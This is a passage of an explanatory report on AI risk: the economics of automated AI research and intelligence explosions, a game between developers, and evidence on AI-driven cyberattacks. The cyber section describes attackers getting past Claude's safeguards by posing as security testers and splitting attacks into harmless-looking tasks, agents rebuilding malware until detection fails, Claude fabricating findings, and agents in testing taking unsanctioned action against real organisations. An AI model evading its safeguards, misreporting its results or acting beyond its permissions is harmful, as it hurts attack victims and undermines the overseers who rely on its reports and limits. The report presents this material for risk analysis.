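- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

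He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from weak models about the dangers of capable ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legal limits on the speed of self-improvement but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

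The botnet forecast is the weakest part of the essay, because Amodei presents it as a worry and gives no probability. The Hugging Face attack is also evidence about loss of control more than about automated research, since the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. But the two risks are connected, because the next swarm will be more dangerous if models gain abilities faster than developers can correct their behaviour.

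Amodei lists misuse and job losses as serious risks alongside automated research, and he treats the pace of research as something that affects all of them. He doesn't claim that automated research would do more direct damage than the other two. His argument is closer to ranking the risks by tractability than by expected harm, and someone could accept it while believing that bioterrorism is the worst thing AI might cause.

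### What the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others claims

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on improvements in software, because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. They claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could cause an intelligence explosion.

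Part of the case for putting automated AI research first is the number of researchers that AI could supply. One estimate is that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, a model used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. This assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models. A company using all its computing power this way would also have none left for customers, and 20 million researchers couldn't all do useful work at once if they were waiting for the same experiments.

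They do not claim that an explosion has begun or is inevitable. They say the productivity gains so far are too small to cause one, and they describe the evidence as mixed and sometimes indirect. Research could slow down because good ideas get harder to find, computing power or data runs short, some tasks are hard to automate, or training a model takes months. AI could also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in general, which would give society more time.

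They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways of constraining an explosion, and prepare for its effects, but they do not call for a halt. They also warn that a government with the power to slow research could use that power against every company except a favoured one.

The paper makes a strong case for starting early, since normal policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion was under way. It doesn't compare the risk with others. It also gives no probability of an explosion, so nobody can calculate an expected harm from it.

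### A game between two developers

Conitzer, who studies game theory, works out when the dangers would lead a developer to hold back. In the model, two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other, but it causes expected damage of r to both.

He considers two extreme cases. In one, the damage adds up, so two projects cause 2r. In the other, the damage is shared, because self-improvement is either disastrous or it isn't, and a second project adds no further risk. The table gives one developer's payoffs.

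| | Other starts | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Starts, damage adds up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Starts, damage is shared | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Holds back, either case | −r | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a developer's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other one does. Self-interest therefore leads both to hold back if r is above 1 and to start if r is below 1. If r is below 1/2, both are better off than if neither had started. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. At r = 3/4, for example, each ends up with −1/2 when both could have had 0.

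When damage is shared and r is above 1, a developer should hold back if the other does. But if the other starts, the danger is already there, so it might as well start too and collect the benefit. At r = 3/2, joining in gives −1/2 and holding back gives −3/2. Both holding back is stable, and so is both starting. (If r is below 1 in this version, both start and both gain.)

Conitzer compares the shared case to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived alone, but each may because the other does. He thinks they could end up doing this by lighting tiny candles for years and then continuing when only large ones are for sale. He says the truth about AI probably lies between his two extremes.

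The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. An agreement needs penalties if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would break a promise to hold back if it could get away with it. In the flammable house, each only needs confidence that the other is holding back, and Amodei's embedded evaluators might provide some. That confidence would be hard to establish between developers in different countries, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Anthropic's June report (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

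Conitzer's payoffs leave out any advantage from being ahead, and adding one makes restraint harder. Without it, both developers would hold back when r = 3/2 and damage adds up. If being left behind lowers a developer's payoff by a further 1, holding back while a rival starts gives −5/2 and joining in gives −2, so each developer holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. If being the only one to start also adds 1, starting alone gives 1/2. Both then start, and each ends up with −2.

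The developers may also disagree about r. One that estimates r at 1/4 will start regardless. If the damage is shared, a more worried rival then does better by starting too, so one optimistic developer could be enough to start both projects.

### Would the change be gradual and visible?

One objection is that research will be automated visibly, one task at a time, leaving time to respond. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 recent papers on self-improving AI and found that nearly all concern improvement against a fixed standard, with people auditing the results. Systems that rewrite their own standards and apply the changes without human review are rare. Choosing which research problems matter also remains a bottleneck.

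But the survey covers only published research, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced work happens inside companies. Gradual change can also happen quickly. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

The objection is a good answer to the fear of a lead that nobody can close, since rivals can copy a leader that advances in small, visible steps. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about slow institutions. The tenants in Conitzer's example could see the candles getting bigger, but seeing a risk grow does not ensure that anyone responds in time.

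### Do companies gain from the story?

AI companies depend on investors, as some of Field and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, and warnings about self-improving AI make their products sound powerful. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published his second essay (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). A rise in one morning's trading is poor evidence of a motive, but it shows that a warning doesn't necessarily scare investors away.

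Conitzer replies that it would be odd to market a product by explaining how much damage it could do, and he finds many of the worried employees sincere. A better reply is that some of the people making the argument don't work for AI companies. Chan's coauthors include the philosopher Hilary Greaves and several academic computer scientists. Not all of them are fully independent of those companies, though. The paper lists Dawn Song at Berkeley, but she signed the July letter as a vice-president at Meta.

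It is also possible to accept the danger but object to the remedy. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that regulation built for companies with armies of lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. He could be right even if every warning is sincere. That is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies draft the rules, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Whether the risk is real depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and those companies own most of the data on that.

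## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

AI could do more of the work of building AI without speeding up progress. Each improvement gives researchers a better tool but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so progress speeds up only if the benefit of better tools outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms for the two outcomes, "foom" if progress accelerates and "fizzle" if it fades.

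In the most careful public study of this question, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop in automated AI research is still too weak to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. That is probably the right reading of the public evidence, but it depends on a few numbers that only the AI companies could measure well.

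### Better tools against harder ideas

Software efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Doubling that total makes software 2.3 times as efficient if r = 1.2 (2^1.2), but only 1.6 times as efficient if r = 0.7.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency once, the total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is

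2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before if r = 1.2, and about 35% more if r = 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months, a rate close to the threefold yearly gain that one widely used study found for language models.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
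|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 26 months | 116 months | 36 years |
| 1 | The same | 8 months | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 5 months | 2.8 months | 4.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 2.2 months | 13 days | 2.3 years |

In the top row, AI does all the research and progress still slows down, so I. J. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't follow automatically. An AI system could also build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, so two forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite can both be reasonable. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave only a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

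The starting pace matters about as much as r. Full automation would probably add a huge number of researchers at once, so the first doubling might take one month instead of eight. With r = 1.2, all ten doublings would then take about six months. Even with r = 0.7, the first four would take under seven months, compared with 32 months at the old pace. Progress could therefore be dangerously fast at first even if it slows in the long run.

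### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and Chan and colleagues rely on them to argue that an intelligence explosion could happen even if new ideas become harder to find. But each estimate is very uncertain, and plausible values fall both above and below 1.

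Ho and Whitfill estimated the research effort in a field by counting its published papers. They point out that this misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work on computer vision, but papers on computer vision don't count as research on language models.

They also estimated r from OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models grew about threefold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of input growth gives an r of about 0.96, just below the level at which progress would sustain itself. This estimate leaves out academic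 research, where inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

With a fixed number of human researchers, nobody expects progress to accelerate. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.8 times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson's (2025) report for the research group Forethought is the usual starting point for this debate. They reason that full automation changes the situation because better software then supplies more researchers. They consider an r above 1 quite possible, but they relied on the same imperfect kind of evidence.

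All these estimates apply a formula far outside the conditions it was made for. The economist Charles Jones developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that, taken literally, it predicts almost instant progress if the number of AI researchers rises fast enough, even though researchers have to wait for some experiments to finish before they can plan the next ones. The formula also includes the number of researchers but not their ability, although a billion copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would discover very little.

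Parker Whitfill coauthored the estimates of r, the September calibration, and the main statistical study of computing power. This overlap is no reason to distrust the work, but agreement among these papers isn't independent confirmation.

### Experiments limited by computing power

AI researchers usually have to test a new idea by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

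How much a chip shortage would slow AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 10% more expensive compared with chips and a laboratory responds by using about 20% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough careful thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers without more chips eventually add almost nothing.

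A standard formula for research effort, with equal weights on labour (L) and computing power (K), is

effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the labour term disappears and effort stops at 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level. With ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, this ceiling is 32 times. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about the same figure: an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress roughly 30-fold. But the ceiling falls quickly as the elasticity does. At 0.67 it is four times, and at 0.5 only twice.

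A 32-fold ceiling on AI research effort still leaves room for a lot of progress. If effort jumps to that ceiling and stays there, with r = 1.2 and no new chips, the first doubling of efficiency takes about eight days instead of eight months. Each later doubling takes 1.8 times as long as the one before, so the seventh takes eight months again. The first six raise efficiency 64-fold in about ten months, which would have taken four years at the old pace. Limited computing power would end this acceleration, but society would already have gone through most of the change.

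Nobody knows the real elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two came out as substitutes in their basic model, but as complements in a second model that accounts for how large the leading AI models have become. The second model captures the fact that an experiment near the size of the best AI models needs far more computing power now than in 2016, so a laboratory with many more chips may not be able to run many more such experiments.

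The basic result has some intuitive support. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed enormously over the years. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of the scarcer one should already have slowed progress drastically, and it hasn't. This argument is good if small experiments are useful, but weaker if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments close to full size, which haven't become nearly as plentiful.

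The speed-up could fizzle out even at an elasticity of exactly 1, where there is no ceiling. Adding researchers without adding chips then increases only the labour input to research, which Ho and Whitfill weight at about a third. They would therefore divide every estimate of r by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63, well below the threshold.

Some algorithms may also need large training runs before they help at all. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. But laboratories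 were buying more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for ideas that work without more chips. AI researchers short of chips might look for such ideas and find some.

In practice, the supply of chips is growing too. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the computing power in Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled between the second and third quarters of the year. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates a second loop through the economy. This loop is slower because it depends on building data centres, which people can block. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

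### The research that AI can't yet do

The model above assumes that AI does all the research, but people still do some of it, and their share can become a bottleneck. Suppose the steps of a research project are done one after another, and people do 20% of the work. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project goes at most five times as fast. For the project to go faster, AI has to take over some of the remaining 20%.

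*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models this distinction. In the model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The tasks are complements, so those left to people limit the gains from efficiency alone. In the simple project above, with μ = 1, each doubling of technology would halve the human share, from 20% to 10%, and raise the limit from five times to ten. With μ = 0.25, the human share would fall only to about 17% and the limit would rise to about six. The model doesn't cover limits on experiments, so a high μ alone wouldn't show that an explosion is possible.

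Chan and colleagues are fairly optimistic that automation can overcome this bottleneck, citing indirect evidence that the hardest tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the others quickly enough. They could be right, but that depends on which tasks are left. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues found that systems improve themselves most where their answers can be checked reliably, such as by a mathematical proof checker or a program's tests. No such check exists for whether a research question is worth a year's work, and without outside feedback, language models have mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and have sometimes made it worse.

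This pattern could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, the total would only halve. Other improvements have a natural limit. If software already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. A few months of very large gains might therefore be weak evidence of how much progress the following year will bring.

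Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. That would reduce the danger in some areas but not necessarily in cybersecurity, where an AI system can also check for itself whether an attack has worked.

### How strong the loop is now

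Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to model every bottleneck by asking how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly better. To measure "slightly better", they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests of AI models. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (extra research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between computing power and index scores, and means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The calculation uses r = 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. The condition then requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 15%. At exactly 15%, the 0.065 points from a 1% efficiency gain raise research effort by 1%, which produces another 1% gain in efficiency.

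For AI research to keep speeding itself up, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only 0.6%, so each gain is smaller than the last.

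Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. If human labour accounts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making people four times as productive raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, if research inputs grew as fast as before, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%.

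| Assumed gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Algorithms improve threefold a year (threshold 15%) | Algorithms improve tenfold a year (threshold 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort rises fourfold | 9% | Fizzle | Foom |
| Research effort rises twofold | 4% | Fizzle | Fizzle |
| Staff become four times as productive, and labour is a third of research | 3% | Fizzle | Fizzle |

Only the most generous combination crosses the threshold. But the 9% is an average, which could hide a rise in the gain per point. If each of the first eight points raised research effort by 3% and each of the last eight by 15%, the total would still be nearly fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

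Automated research can still be worrying if the loop stays below the threshold, because doubling the pace of progress is enough to strain slow institutions. In this model, if staff and chips kept growing at the same rates, a gain of 9% per point would eventually make progress 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and a gain of 3% would make it 1.2 times as fast.

On November 4, after this calibration, Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for its index. A change of units alone wouldn't affect the result, because the gain per point and the 6.5 would change in opposite directions. But if the new method moves some models closer together and others further apart, the calculation will need redoing.

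### Code, productivity and pace

The share of code that AI writes, the productivity of researchers, and the pace of AI progress are different quantities, though people often treat them as the same. AI can write a very high share of the code while the pace of progress barely changes.

Take an engineer who spends 40% of her time writing code. AI now writes 80% of that code, and suppose, generously, that this takes none of her time. She has saved 32% of her working week, so she can do about 1.5 times as much. If labour is a third of research effort, total effort rises by about 14%, and so at first does the pace of progress. An 80% share of code has turned into 14% faster progress. (The 40% is invented, but 80% is roughly what Anthropic reports for its own code.)

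The example leaves out ways AI could help more. The engineer might attempt projects she would never have had time for, and AI might suggest better experiments, which would save computing power as well as labour. The example also leaves out the time she spends checking the AI's code.

Claude "led" 26% of research at Anthropic in August, a measure closer to the first quantity than to the other two. If that work used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, they could do about 1.35 times as much. The actual gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, if Claude also does work that nobody would have done before.

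Most measurements of productivity rely on people's opinions of their own work. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Self-reports can be badly wrong, but the results may also differ because Anthropic's staff have better tools or more suitable tasks. Anthropic also counted the lines of code that each engineer added per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This measure is more objective, but AI can easily inflate it by writing longer programs than necessary.

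OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by AI systems writing code had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds these systems worth the computing power. But the figure measures computing power used, not research progress, and it means little without the starting share, since growth from 0.05% to 5% and growth from 0.5% to 50% are both 100-fold. If progress didn't speed up after such an increase, that would be evidence that automated AI research does little to speed itself up.

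Tests of research skill are more direct, and their results are mixed. According to the developers' own technical reports, AI systems generally beat people given eight to 40 hours at optimisation problems, but often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with human researchers' choices. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that AI lacks the judgment for research, though choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a field.

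Open-ended research seems harder for AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who had AI systems attempt four research projects on their own and found weaknesses in taste and execution. Studies that test ideas by carrying them out are more informative, because an idea can look excellent on paper and fail in practice. However, four attempts are very few, and newer models may do better.

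None of these numbers measures the pace of progress, so they can't confirm Amodei's claim that it has risen sharply since the summer. A faster pace could also come from more chips, staff or data.

### Results that would settle the dispute

The most convincing sign of runaway self-improvement would be a faster drop, with each generation of models, in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability, even after researchers account for growth in staff, chips and data. There is too little published data to check this. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimates of the compute used to train models released since 2024 are uncertain, and that there is almost no information about how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research.

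They ask companies to publish these figures, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Companies may refuse because the figures would help competitors, but they could give the figures to a government or an outside auditor instead.

Experiments could separate AI's contribution from other factors. A company could randomly assign its research teams either the newest model or the previous one, give them the same chips, and compare how much each team improves training efficiency over several months. If each new index point added well over 15% to what the teams achieved, for several models in a row, that would be strong evidence against the fizzle view. If the gain stayed around 3% while spending on AI researchers kept multiplying, that would be strong evidence against the foom view. The 15% threshold would need updating as estimates of r improve.

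Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring the compute bottleneck by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They would also check whether ideas that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and estimate how much of past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Few organisations outside the leading companies could afford the large runs.

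Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper version. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they expect little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, the inputs are complements, and a company that suddenly gained many automated researchers would soon run short of chips to support their work. A company could collect the managers' guesses in an afternoon, though they would be a poor substitute for an experiment.

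## The case for putting misuse first, and the evidence on cyberattacks

The argument for putting misuse first does not depend on AI research speeding itself up. Criminals and spies already use language models to break into computer systems, and people who rank misuse first think attacks could get much worse without any further advance in AI. They add that small groups can do the damage, and that developers and defenders can act against it now.

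The evidence on cyberattacks supports most of this case. AI agents have done most of the work in real break-ins, and scores on simulated attacks rose sharply in 2026. It is much less clear how much extra damage AI has caused, or whether attackers or defenders will gain more from better models.

### Cheap attacks with existing models

*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) makes one of the clearest cases for putting misuse first. Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He thinks attacks on a huge scale don't require models much better than those of early 2025, while mass unemployment would require considerably better ones.

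His main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into handing over money or a password. Most phishing messages are generic and easy to spot. A convincing one, such as a fake request from the victim's boss to pay a real supplier, takes a person hours or days to research, so criminals save that effort for valuable targets. A language model can do the same research for a tiny fraction of the cost.

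Suppose, with invented numbers, that a personalised scam costs $200 in labour, fools one person in 50, and brings in $2,000 when it works. The average return is $40, so the criminal would lose $160 per attempt and doesn't try it. If a model cuts the cost to $1, the same scam makes an average of $39 per attempt, and targeting almost everyone becomes profitable, even if the model is no more persuasive than a human criminal. People would probably become warier, but the scam would lose money only if its success rate fell below one in 2,000.

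Another argument for putting misuse first is that AI may let a lone attacker do what once took a team, which would make many more people potential attackers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a political activist with stolen access to AI models and several profit-seeking individuals each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop also highlights a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

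Targets are also plentiful, because most modern infrastructure depends on software. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the survey of 272 experts, gives this as a reason for ranking cyberattacks highly. He says that AI helps people who couldn't hack before and makes existing hackers faster (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

Finally, some measures against misuse are available today. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests and ban users who make such requests, and everyone else can install updates and restrict access to their systems. Much of this is worth doing even if every forecast about AI is wrong, because it also helps stop human hackers. This is probably the best argument for putting misuse first, as neither job losses nor automated AI research has remedies that are as ready to use.

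Carlini doesn't claim that misuse matters more than every other risk. He also worries about job losses and concentrated power, and he wants people who worry about different harms to stop fighting one another. He orders several harms by how capable a model would have to be to cause them. That order is a good guide to which harm could come first, but not to which would be the largest.

### What a model does during an attack

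A serious attack on an organisation has several stages, which used to require different specialists. The table outlines the division of work, drawing on Anthropic's investigations and Carlini's essay.

| Stage | What the model can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Examine many systems at once and make sense of unfamiliar ones | Choose the targets |
| Writing code | Write and test exploits, and rewrite malware that security software detects | Approve the attack, in some cases |
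| Deceiving people | Research victims, write personalised messages and keep up long conversations | Decide whom to deceive and why |
| Using stolen data | Read huge amounts of material and pick out what is valuable | Decide what to keep, sell or use for extortion |

Scale matters at every stage of an attack. An AI system can attack several companies at the same time and keep a record of each, while a human team that breaks into one has to start again with the next.

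*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is an early detailed account of such an attack. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

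The attackers got around Claude's training by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attacks into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could run roughly five to ten times as many attacks.

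That calculation is too generous if many of the extra attacks fail, and only a handful of these succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results.

The 80 to 90% figure also doesn't measure uplift, because a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with human hackers, only more slowly. The account is Anthropic's own, including the claim about who was responsible. The company could see what the attackers did with Claude, but not with other models.

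### Attacks since the 2025 campaign

The later cases are more serious. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

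Other attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, attackers started with a single stolen credential and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

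The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. This supports Carlini's claim that serious misuse doesn't require further advances.

Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by how well they organise AI systems to carry out an attack, rather than by their technical skill. About two-thirds of the accounts used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

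These sources show that misuse is happening, but not how common it is. The 832 accounts are only the ones Anthropic caught, and the company says it chose the cases in its September report because they were unusually notable or novel.

The size of the harm is even harder to estimate. Anthropic mainly describes victims and stolen records, which are hard to compare with lost wages. An overall figure, such as the FBI's total for reported cybercrime, includes many crimes that would have happened without AI. If a gang breaks into ten companies with AI and would have broken into six without it, AI is responsible for four break-ins. Investigators can count the break-ins that happened, but they have to guess how many would have happened without AI.

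AI agents carried out several intrusions in 2026 without human instruction, so these don't count as misuse under the definition used here. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another, in which agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on their own. Its main test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker who already has a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

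AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last row of the table comes from The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

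| Model | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 steps on average, never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly completed the full simulation |

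Ten attempts per model are too few to reliably distinguish a score of 3 from a score of 6. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The trend across models is more convincing than any one comparison, and the average number of steps is more informative than the number of complete attacks.

Success on a long attack can also rise quickly when a model becomes slightly more reliable. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. A model would need to succeed at 96.3% of individual steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. Improving by about two percentage points per step would double the number of successful attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but this compounding helps explain how a model can go from never finishing to finishing often within a few months.

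AISI has a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control technology. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it and got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI measures the pace of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

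In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any single model changed the later estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. About six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. At one doubling every 4.7 months, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken almost two years. AISI says it can't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

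AISI also can't determine the longest task these models could handle, because its own longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Six long tasks are a small sample, and the human times for some of them are estimates. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so that it can compare models over time. This limit makes the models look weaker than they are. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that models are becoming able to handle longer tasks.

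### OpenAI's Critical designation

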